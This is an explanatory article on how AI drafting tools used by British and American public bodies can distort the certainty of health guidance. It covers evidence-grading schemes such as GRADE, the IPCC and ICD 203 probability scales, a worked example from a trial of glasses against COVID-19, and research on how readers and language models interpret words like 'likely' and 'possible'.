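# How AI drafting assistants should convey scientific uncertainty in official public guidance

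## AI drafting tools in government and the kinds of scientific uncertainty

A drafting assistant is a language model that officials use to write or rewrite text that a person reviews before publication. The British government has run one for its press and campaign staff since late 2023, and public health agencies in the United States use similar tools for advisories, outreach messages and social media posts. Much of what a health agency publishes rests on evidence that is incomplete or still changing, such as a single season of data on a vaccine. The agency has to advise people anyway, and its wording also shows them how sure it is. When a language model writes the first draft, its wording determines how certain the agency sounds unless somebody corrects it.

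### From a study to a reader

Public guidance starts with researchers, who run studies. A panel or an agency's own scientists then gather the studies and judge how far they support a claim. They express that judgment as a grade, such as high, moderate, low or very low, called the certainty of evidence. Officials use this assessment to make a recommendation. The strength of the recommendation, meaning how firmly the authority advises the action, does not have to match the grade. For example, an agency may firmly tell a town to boil its water on weak evidence of contamination, because boiling water is easy and not doing so could lead to an outbreak. A communicator then drafts the public text, and colleagues review it before the public reads it.

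The people who judge the evidence are often not the people who write about it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of research and practice across many fields, distinguishes those who assess an uncertainty from those who communicate it. Its opening example shows how caveats can be lost between the two. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Joint Intelligence Committee had warned in its non-public assessments that the intelligence had limits, but the dossier omitted those warnings or did not state them clearly enough. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion but called the loss "a serious weakness". It happened partly because the government wanted a document it could use to argue its case, while the committee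 had set out to give a dispassionate assessment.

The assessors in that case had written down their doubts, but the rewritten version left them out. The same thing can happen to a health notice, though the case involved neither health nor AI. A certainty distortion is a change in how certain a claim sounds when a person or program rewrites it, whether the claim ends up sounding more certain or less.

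The obvious use of a language model in this chain is to write the draft, but it can also summarise the studies beforehand or check a colleague's text afterwards. Summarising is probably riskier, because everyone later in the chain then works from the summary and fewer people see the original findings.

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then trains it further to follow instructions. When it answers a request, it predicts each fragment from the request and the text so far. It produces words such as "may" and "will" in the same way. Training can bring its use of these words closer to the state of the evidence, but the basic procedure does not ensure that they match.

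Without outside material, a model can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date. Many tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This supplies newer and more specific material, but the passages may lack caveats that appear elsewhere in the document, the model may drop caveats that the passages do include, and it can still invent citations.

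### Assist, the British government's tool

Government Communications, the part of the Cabinet Office that leads the profession of government press officers and campaign staff, built its own drafting assistant, Assist. The prototype dates from November 2023 and the live service from April 2025, according to the OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026). The fullest public description is the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, one of the transparency records in which British public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use.

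About 6,500 people had access to Assist in October 2025, but fewer used it. *The People Factor* (2025), Government Communications' guide to rolling out such tools, reported that by May 2025 over half of government communicators had tried Assist and over 30% of its users were logging in weekly. The guide also claims a 70% "adoption rate", but that is the share of communicators who had finished the training, so the share who had tried Assist is the better measure of use.

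Assist runs on a general commercial model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. The Cabinet Office states that Government Communications had no part in training it. What the team added sits around the model:

- a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies users' requests
- more than 50 ready-made prompts for common tasks
- a search of GOV.UK, the government's website
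- a small document library for retrieval, which users can switch on or off

Specialists cut the library documents by hand into self-contained sections, and software does the same automatically for any file that a user uploads.

In October 2025 the library held seven documents. Six concern the craft of communication: the profession's operating model, a guide to accessible content, a template for inclusive communications, the British Sign Language Act with its guidance, a set of principles for changing behaviour, and a method for evaluating campaigns. The seventh is the Plan for Change, which states the government's policy goals. Judging by their titles, none is about the certainty of evidence. The Cabinet Office says only that the system prompt serves to "optimise outputs for government communications", without saying whether it includes instructions on how to word uncertain findings.

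A communicator can upload an evidence review, and the GOV.UK search may find one. But the grade of the evidence will appear in the draft only if the communicator or the search supplies it and the model includes it.

The Cabinet Office last updated the record on 27 October 2025, and Government Communications' current web page, *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, still links to it as the technical overview. The team says it regularly reviews the model and the library, so either may have changed since.

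Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025) sensibly tells users to treat the output as a first draft, check facts against official sources and judge accuracy for themselves. It also warns that Assist has no access to real-time information or current news. That is a serious limit for advice on a subject that is still changing. If a journal withdraws a study on Monday, a draft produced on Tuesday will reflect the withdrawal only if a GOV.UK page already does or the user supplies the information.

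Neither of the two case studies on Government Communications' page about Assist concerns health advice. In the closer one, *STOP project using Assist to transform the UK's crisis communication preparedness*, a central team describes how it helped 17 departments draft emergency communication plans. The team wrote a detailed prompt, the departments used Assist to produce drafts, and the team then used Assist again to evaluate the plans and recommend improvements. Staff reviewed all of the outputs. The team estimates that this saved 150 hours and quotes pleased users, but it gives no figures on accuracy. If the model tends to phrase things too confidently, it may well not flag that phrasing as a fault when it evaluates the plans, so much depends on the human reviewers.

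In *The People Factor*, the Assist team at Government Communications warns that the "human in the loop" may lack the expertise or time to check outputs properly, and that there is little guidance on how to train people for the job. Heloise Dunlop, an Institute for Government researcher who has studied Assist, told Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, that the tool works partly because training is mandatory and its builders paid attention to human error.

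### The CDC and American health departments

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, adopted generative AI in 2023. The CDC says it was the first federal agency to give all its staff a generative chatbot. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says the department has since made ChatGPT available to all its employees.

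The CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* is a guide for state, tribal, local and territorial agencies that draws on the CDC's own experience. The CDC estimates in the guide that its internal tool saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, mainly on writing content and code. This estimate comes from an internal, unpublished analysis of chatbot usage, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The CDC also counts 103 uses of AI across the agency, including synthesising literature on emerging threats, which means AI is used to review evidence as well as to draft text.

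The guide describes generative AI as "a drafting and synthesis aid, not an authority". One of its principles is that outputs should "note limits and uncertainties", which is more than the public material on Assist offers. But the principle is only half a line long and does not specify which uncertainties belong in a public text, how to phrase them or who decides. More detailed official rules exist elsewhere. The CDC adds that other agencies do not have to follow its principles.

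The CDC reports that local health departments already use generative AI to draft plain-language advisories, multilingual messages and social media posts about respiratory season and heat, and that these drafts go through the usual communication and leadership review. The CDC also cites a national survey in which drafting communications was the most common use of AI among local departments that had adopted it.

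That finding is accurate, but it rests on very few departments. The National Association of County and City Health Officials, which published the survey, reports in *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024) that it invited 1,200 departments in January and February 2024 and 43% replied. Only 5% of respondents, around 25 departments, were using AI. Another 84% had no plans to use it in the following year, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* (2024).

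Those numbers quickly became outdated. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey that 54 of the state's 111 local districts answered. Of these, 83% knew of AI use among their staff, 28% had a written policy on it, and 65% had received no formal training. Districts that use AI may have been more likely to reply, so 83% could be too high for Ohio as a whole, but even a much lower true figure would be well above 5%.

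Results for state and territorial agencies are more mixed. *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), from the association of their chief health officials (ASTHO), found that 30% used AI to create content and reports, 30% used it for administrative efficiency, and 16% used it for communications campaigns and community engagement. About a third did not use it at all. Drafting is therefore a common use at both the local and state levels, but the claim that communications drafting is the most common use rests on a small group of early local adopters. None of these figures shows how many published advisories began as AI drafts.

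*Getting Started With AI* (Wells, 2026), written with a working group of local health communicators, advises communicators to ask the model for a source and a link for each claim, restrict it to credible sources, and have people review everything before it goes out. This is good advice for checking whether a claim is true, but it does not cover how certain the claim should sound, which a fact-check can miss. Suppose a review concludes, with low certainty, that air purifiers in classrooms reduce sick days, and the draft reads "Air purifiers in classrooms reduce sick days." The source exists, the link works and the finding points the right way, but the draft omits the low certainty. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know what kind of uncertainty the source reported and look for it in the draft.

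### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Van der Bles and colleagues consider only epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about something that people could in principle find out. This excludes chance, since no study will establish which of two similar people will catch flu next winter. They distinguish three things one can be uncertain about (a fact, a number or a scientific hypothesis) and two levels of uncertainty.

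Direct uncertainty is uncertainty about the fact or number itself, often given as a range. For example, guidance might say, "The vaccine cut hospital admissions by between 40% and 60%." Indirect uncertainty comes from the quality of the evidence behind the claim. The same guidance might add, "That estimate comes from one small study, which did not assign people to groups at random." Communicators usually express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or as a grade, and the best-known grading system in medicine is GRADE.

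A claim can have little sampling error but a lot of uncertainty from biased or inaccurate data. A vaccine study of two million medical records, for example, may give a very narrow uncertainty range and still mislead if the people who chose vaccination were already healthier. Van der Bles and colleagues make this point with migration statistics. Sampling error is easy to calculate and publish as a range, but the error from an unrepresentative sample or inaccurate answers is hard to calculate and may be larger. An AI draft that copies the range accurately can therefore still leave out most of the uncertainty.

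Official labels can also blur the levels. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". The category reflects the strength of the evidence for a link, not the size of the risk. A summary that cites only the label would encourage readers to assume, wrongly, that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

Van der Bles and colleagues found nine ways people express direct uncertainty in practice and ordered them by how precisely they can convey the amount of uncertainty. The table applies their list to one invented claim about a vaccine.

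| Form of expression | Example |
|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | A chart of how probable each level of effectiveness is |
| Summary of a distribution | "It prevented 50% of admissions (95% confidence interval 40% to 60%)." |
| Rounded figure or range | "It prevents between 40% and 60% of admissions." |
| Predefined category | "It is likely to prevent at least 40% of admissions", where the agency has defined "likely" as a 66% to 100% chance |
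| Qualifying words | "It probably prevents around half of admissions." |
| List of possibilities | "Admissions fell because of the vaccine, a milder virus or both." |
| Mention that uncertainty exists | "We cannot be sure how well it works." |
| No mention | "It prevents half of admissions." |
| Explicit denial | "There is no doubt that it prevents half of admissions." |

The eighth form is common in official communication. One example in the paper is a calculator that puts its user's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 12.3%, with no range. A rewrite can move a claim from the second row to the eighth while keeping every figure correct. Shortening a text tends to do this, and short, plain text is much of what officials want from a drafting assistant. The table does not rank the forms by merit, because when an agency knows very little, saying "we cannot be sure" is more honest than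 giving a range that no evidence supports.

### Four types of uncertainty in communication research

Researchers who test how readers react to uncertainty need to know which type they are showing them. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments and sorted the messages by four types of uncertainty. The examples here are again invented.

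- Deficient uncertainty is a gap in knowledge: "No trial of this vaccine has yet included pregnant women."
- Technical uncertainty is numerical error, given as a range or a probability: "The test misses between 5 and 10 of every 100 infections."
- Scientific uncertainty is the provisional nature of all science: "This advice reflects current research, which later studies may revise."
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts: "Specialists disagree about whether healthy adults need a yearly booster."

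The typology classifies uncertainty by its source, while the direct and indirect levels classify it by what it is about, so uncertainty from the same source can be direct or indirect. For example, experts may disagree about a number, which is direct uncertainty, or about whether the studies deserve any weight, which is indirect. Technical uncertainty, however, is nearly always direct.

A drafting assistant should not treat these types of uncertainty as interchangeable, even though they all sound cautious. It might rewrite the sentence about pregnant women as "Experts are divided on whether the vaccine is safe in pregnancy", which reports a dispute that may not exist. Or it might write "Research is ongoing", which is true of almost everything and leaves out the one specific thing a pregnant reader would want to know. The first version may also do more harm with readers, since Gustafson and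 Rice found that most of the negative effects in the literature came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement.

### Hedges and calibration

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Some hedges make the claim less certain, as in "The drug may shorten the illness." Others narrow its scope, as in "In this study of men over 65, the drug shortened the illness." Deleting the second kind turns a finding about some people into a claim about everyone.

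Counting hedges is a poor way to judge a draft, because a hedge in the wording doesn't show how uncertain the evidence is. "The vaccine may cause a fever" is accurate whether fever follows one dose in ten or one in a million, and the reader can't tell which from the word "may."

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence prove true. Written out, a source is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

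P(claim is true | stated confidence is *p*) = *p*.

For example, a health agency says on 100 separate occasions that there is an 80% chance flu admissions will rise the following week, and admissions rise about 80 of those times.

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so one "80% likely" forecast that fails does not show that the agency was overconfident. One in five such forecasts should fail. Words can be scored for calibration only if they have an agreed value, as "likely" does when the agency has defined it as a 66% to 100% chance. "May" has no such value and cannot be scored. A calibrated source can still be useless. If admissions rise in 60% of all weeks, an agency that forecasts a 60% chance of a rise every week is perfectly calibrated but gives a hospital no help in deciding when to open extra beds.

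It may take years to establish whether a claim about a new virus is true, but public guidance may have to be published the same day. Reviewers therefore cannot wait for outcomes to evaluate a draft, but they can compare it with the evidence assessment to see whether it expresses the same degree of certainty. If the assessors graded the evidence as low certainty and the draft uses "will", reviewers can change the verb before publication. This check only tests whether the draft is faithful to the assessment, so a draft can pass and still be wrong if the assessors were wrong.

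## Words, numbers and labels for stating confidence

A reviewer can compare a draft with the evidence assessment only if the assessor and the drafter mean the same thing by the same words. Medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis each have an official vocabulary for stating confidence, and the three conflict in places. Describing the results of a small Norwegian trial, which tested whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19, in each vocabulary shows how they differ.

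### The glasses trial

*Effect of Wearing Glasses on Risk of Infection With SARS-CoV-2* (Fretheim, Elgersma and colleagues, 2022) reported a randomised trial of 3,717 adults who did not regularly wear glasses. The researchers asked roughly half to wear glasses or sunglasses near other people outside the home for two weeks, and encouraged the rest not to.

The main outcome was a positive test in Norway's national register. In the glasses group, 68 of 1,852 people had one (3.7%), compared with 65 of 1,865 in the comparison group (3.5%). The difference was 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 1.4), so the data fit anything from one fewer positive test per 100 people with glasses to slightly more than one extra.

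Participants' own reports showed a difference in the opposite direction. In the glasses group 9.6% reported a positive test, against 11.5% in the comparison group, a difference of −1.9 points (−3.9 to 0.1). The register probably missed many infections, because the Norwegian authorities cut back their testing advice just before recruitment opened and again ten days into it. The self-reports included more cases, but participants knew which group they were in, and that may have affected what they noticed and reported. The trial was also far too small, as the researchers had planned for about 22,000 people.

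Here is a bad draft of public advice based on this trial:

> Wearing glasses cuts your risk of COVID-19 by 17%. Everyone should wear glasses in crowded places.

The 17% is a real figure, from the self-reported cases. But the draft runs together three things that an official text should keep apart:

- **The size of the effect** is how much glasses change the chance of infection. The self-reports suggest about two fewer cases per 100 people.
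- **The certainty of the evidence** is how far the trial supports that figure, which is not very far.
- **The strength of the recommendation** is how firmly the authority tells people to wear glasses. Fretheim and colleagues did not recommend it at all.

The size of an effect doesn't indicate the quality of the evidence for it. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "strong" to describe effects, evidence and advice.

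The opposite draft, "Glasses do not protect against COVID-19", is just as bad. It treats an inconclusive result as proof of no effect.

A drafting assistant can mislead readers even when it copies a figure accurately. Fretheim and colleagues print the relative risk for registered cases as 1.10, which an assistant would report as "10% more infections". The counts give about 1.05. The printed figure looks like 1.05 rounded to 1.1 with a zero added, and a later review repeats the 1.10.

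### How GRADE rates evidence

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) sets out the full procedure. A panel first defines the question by specifying the people, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes that matter to patients. It then gathers the studies and estimates the effect on each outcome. Next, it rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. It writes a recommendation only after completing these ratings.

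*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified restatement of the GRADE system, sets the starting rating at high for randomised trials and low for non-randomised studies. Non-randomised studies start lower because people who choose a treatment differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment cannot fully remove those differences.

The panel can then lower the rating for five reasons:

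- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies could have distorted the result.
- **Imprecision:** the range around the estimate is wide enough to support different conclusions.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared. A set of small, industry-funded studies should raise suspicion.

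BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists three reasons to raise a rating: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the remaining differences between the groups would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

For the glasses trial, the rating starts at high because the researchers assigned people at random. It drops one level for risk of bias because participants knew their group and 13% never answered the final survey. The glasses group also wore face masks more often (40% wore them at least half the time, against 30% of the other group), so masks may account for some of the difference. The rating drops another level, to low, for imprecision, because the interval includes both benefit and harm. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) also rated the evidence of benefit as low,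 citing the wide margin of error and important study limitations.

GRADE's starting rating matters when a drafting assistant summarises a boldly worded paper. *Eyeglasses and risk of COVID-19 transmission*, an observational study, found lower odds of infection among people who always wear glasses. It found no such benefit for contact lenses, and describes this difference as "strongly suggesting a causal relationship". Under GRADE, the evidence still starts at low certainty, even with this clever comparison. An assistant that repeats "strongly" will overstate it.

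GRADE ratings are disciplined judgments, not measurements. Guyatt and colleagues describe three review teams that used different rules for when a study counts as having a high risk of bias: one serious flaw, two out of seven, or three out of eight. They concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. Two competent panels can therefore rate the same evidence one level apart. Study design alone doesn't determine the rating either. A study of more than 97,000 colonoscopies had no comparison group, yet it gives high-certainty figures for serious bleeding (1.64 per 1,000) and perforation (0.85 per 1,000), because these almost never happen without the procedure.

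The four levels have standard phrases. The definitions below follow *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw disorders, and the phrases follow *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, a review of monitoring patients at home.

| Certainty | What it means | Important benefit | Smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
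| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces" | "reduces slightly" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could differ substantially | "probably reduces" | "probably reduces slightly" |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | "may reduce" | "may reduce slightly" |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | "uncertain whether it reduces" | "uncertain whether it reduces" |

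In this scheme, the verb phrase indicates how certain the evidence is, and the adverb indicates the size of the effect. "Glasses may slightly reduce the chance of COVID-19" means that low-certainty evidence ("may") suggests a small effect ("slightly"). A rewrite that drops either word changes the claim. A specialist will notice the change, but an ordinary reader has no reason to suspect that "may" is a technical term.

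### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE recommendations are either strong or weak (many panels now say "conditional" for weak). A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the recommended option, while a weak one means that informed people would reasonably differ. According to *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013), the strength depends on the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how much people's values vary, and the cost.

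Because certainty is only one of the four factors, excellent evidence can lead to a weak recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for one kind of advanced lung cancer. High-quality trials show that it extends life by a few months on average but adds side effects. Patients will differ on whether the extra months are worth the side effects, so a panel may reasonably make only a weak recommendation.

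The reverse is rarer. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advises panels to make strong recommendations only on high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. Andrews and colleagues describe five such situations, and MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, still listed the same five in January 2025:

1. The situation threatens life and weak evidence suggests a benefit. A panel strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for patients in hospital with H5N1 avian flu, on very low-quality evidence, partly because the disease is so severe.
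2. The evidence of benefit is weak, but the evidence of harm or high cost is strong. Panels can firmly advise against whole-body scans to look for cancer in this way.
3. Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and strong evidence shows that one does less harm. For one early stomach lymphoma, drugs that clear a bacterium come before radiation or surgery.
4. Strong evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is harmful. This is why panels steer pregnant women away from certain blood pressure drugs.
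5. The benefit is modest and well established, but weak evidence points to a possible catastrophe. Testosterone for men with prostate cancer is the example.

In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong. The boil-water notice in the previous section is closest to the first.

Andrews and colleagues use hormone replacement therapy as a cautionary example. In the 1990s, weak evidence from observational studies suggested that it substantially cut heart disease in women after menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Guideline panels issued advice that doctors took as strong, and many doctors urged their patients to start treatment. Randomised trials later found no such heart benefit, at least in women well past menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. A weak recommendation would have left cautious women room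 to decline.

Glasses fit none of the five situations. Fretheim and colleagues conclude that the trial does not establish a benefit from recommending glasses, but that they are worth considering because they are simple and cheap and have few drawbacks. The Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* concludes that the same numbers support no policy conclusion. Both regard the evidence as weak, but they differ on whether a cheap measure deserves a mention anyway. A draft that said "Scientists disagree about whether glasses work" would misdescribe a disagreement about advice as one about evidence.

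### The IPCC and ICD 203 scales

GRADE's phrases have no numbers attached. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used two scales since its 2010 guidance to authors. One has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. *ClimateX* (2023), a data set of sentences from IPCC reports, cites an analysis by Janzwood that found broad use of this scale across chapters and reports. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that IPCC authors mostly leave "very low" confidence statements out of the final reports.

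The IPCC's other scale expresses likelihood, with a probability range for each term. In the previous section's terms, the likelihood scale conveys direct uncertainty and the confidence scale conveys indirect uncertainty.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies. Its 2015 version gives probability ranges and lets analysts state their confidence, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

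| Term | IPCC likelihood | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC) / almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The same word can mean different things on the IPCC and ICD 203 scales. A 60% chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst using ICD 203 and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely", whereas ICD 203 divides its scale into separate bands. ICD 203 treats "probable" as a synonym for "likely", meaning 55% to 80%, while GRADE's "probably" means moderate certainty and has no percentage. A language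 model's training data almost certainly includes all of these uses, so the model may not keep to the agency's unless the prompt specifies it.

The glasses trial shows why a likelihood scale needs a confidence scale beside it. If the trial had no bias and nobody had a prior view about glasses, a rough calculation from the counts of self-reported cases gives a 97% chance that glasses reduce infections. That is "very likely" on the IPCC's scale and "almost certain" on ICD 203's. The same calculation on the registered cases gives about 38%, or "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the no-bias assumption is not safe. IPCC authors may leave out the confidence level beside a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so by that rule nobody should publish the 97% on its own.

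### How readers understand the words

Official definitions help only if readers use them. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) recounts an early survey by Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, in which 23 intelligence officers gave different numbers for expressions common in their own reports. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which members of the public took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common.

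People agree on how to rank words that express confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 expressions, and the group's answers rose steadily from the least confident expression to the most. Readers will therefore know that "very likely" expresses more confidence than "likely", but not how much more.

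*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries and 17 languages understood the IPCC's probability terms. Readers consistently placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought readers closer to the official meaning.

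Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numeric range appears beside the term. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ICD 203's terms on 924 people. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the standard when people had no guide to the terms. This rose to 66% when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", though a third of interpretations still did not match. Putting the ranges in a click-to-open table or a mouse-over note gave no substantial improvement. An agency that defines "likely" on a separate methods page should therefore assume that most readers never learn the definition.

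### How language models read the same words

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some probability words but not others. In a much broader test, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven terms, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

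The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for the other words. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50, so the word is more ambiguous than its average suggests. Drafters should probably avoid it wherever the probability matters.

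If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than readers have in mind, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure them too much. Petridis and colleagues found some sign that the models' upward shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely", by about 2 points on average, but the result was borderline and they treat it as suggestive. They also tested the words without surrounding text, used only one set of instructions, and compared the models with human averages that are decades old. How a model interprets a word on its own is only indirect evidence of when it will choose that word in a health notice.

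A second experiment resembled drafting more closely. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and later asked the same model what number the word meant. The error is |*x* − *x̂*|, averaged over 150 trials, where *x* is the first number and *x̂* the second. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it uses only a few distinct numbers. With *k* evenly spaced values, each covers a band 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, so the minimum average error is 25/*k*.

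GPT-5.5 did best, with an error of 4.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the British government's Assist in October 2025, had an error of 6.0; the lowest possible error with the nine values it used was 2.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, had an error of 15.0, and four of the smaller models did worse than always answering 50. Choosing a cheaper model for a drafting tool can therefore affect how well its words match its numbers. These models are no longer the newest, and the result covers only each model's consistency with itself, so even a model with a perfect score could use words that readers interpret differently.

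Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. Some small models gave stranger answers when asked to explain. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, once interpreted "impossible" as a 90% chance.

What a model has learned about a topic can also affect how it interprets other people's expressions of confidence. Petridis and colleagues report that Belém and colleagues found models assigning a higher probability to the same expression when the statement it accompanied agreed with what the models had learned. People do this too, but far less. This matters when the evidence contradicts common belief. If an assessment calls a popular remedy "unlikely" to help and the model has absorbed the popular view, it may interpret "unlikely" as a higher probability than the assessors meant.

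Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined the words models use to express confidence in their own answers. They collected people's confidence ratings for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each, and checked whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used less confident words when their answers were wrong. The words helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Like Petridis and colleagues, Duan, Liu and colleagues found that models treat "possible" as more confident than people do.

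The proposed remedy is a program that learns, from a model's record of right and wrong answers, how likely the model is to be right when it uses each confidence word. This is useful for software that has to decide whether to trust the model, but it doesn't help with public guidance, because the public will still read "possible" in its own way. An agency instead needs a short list of terms, defined by what people take them to mean, that the drafting tool has to follow. Where the source gives a number, the draft should keep it.

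### Writing the glasses advice well

Here is a better draft of the glasses advice:

> Wearing glasses or sunglasses near other people may slightly lower your chance of catching COVID-19. We are not very confident about this, because the evidence comes from one trial with important weaknesses. In that trial, 96 of every 1,000 people in the glasses group reported a positive test, compared with 115 of every 1,000 in the other group. Official test records showed no clear difference. You may want to wear glasses during a surge if they are comfortable and you can see well in them. We are not advising everyone to do so.

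The first sentence uses GRADE's phrase for a small effect supported by low-certainty evidence. The second repeats the low certainty in everyday words, for readers who don't know that "may" signals it, and gives the reason. The counts show the size of the effect less dramatically than "17%" would, and the fourth sentence guards against selecting the more flattering outcome. The last two sentences make the advice conditional and say who might reasonably follow it.

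The draft leaves out the margin of error. An agency could add, "The true difference could be as large as 39 fewer cases per 1,000 people, or there could be no benefit at all." Researchers have used this same example to test whether such a statement helps.

### What readers made of it

Holst and colleagues ran two parallel randomised trials in 2023, one in the United States and one in Norway, with adults who did not regularly wear glasses. Each participant read one of six summaries of the glasses trial. The summaries described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE language, in plain language (such as "not very confident") or not explicitly, and each of these versions came both with and without the margin of error. The analysis included 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians.

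The main question was how sure readers were about the effect of glasses. The researchers counted one of the four possible answers, "mixed but more unsure than sure", as correct. They also asked whether readers agreed that not enough is known to be sure, and counted agreement as correct.

| Certainty wording | Margin of error | How sure: US correct | How sure: Norway correct | Not enough known: US agreed | Not enough known: Norway agreed |
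|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20.9% | 42.5% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| None | Yes | 21.6% | 46.5% | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| Plain | No | 37.4% | 52.6% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Plain | Yes | 27.8% | 36.7% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| GRADE | No | 32.9% | 42.3% | 79.7% | 78.9% |
| GRADE | Yes | 21.8% | 48.0% | 72.3% | 88.0% |

Plain wording without the margin did best on the main question in both countries. In the combined trials, it raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.88), though the Norwegian result alone was inconclusive. GRADE wording had no clear effect. This is a problem for any agency that copies GRADE phrases directly into public text, because phrases that work for specialists apparently do little to help other readers.

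The scores are low. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, and Americans who saw no certainty wording scored slightly below that. However, the marking was strict. A reader who answered "very unsure" about low-certainty evidence got no credit, although that is a much smaller mistake than "very sure". The second question was less strict, and 89% of Americans who read the plain version without the margin understood that the evidence was insufficient, compared with 67% of those who saw no certainty wording. Most readers in Norway already knew this, which left little room for improvement.

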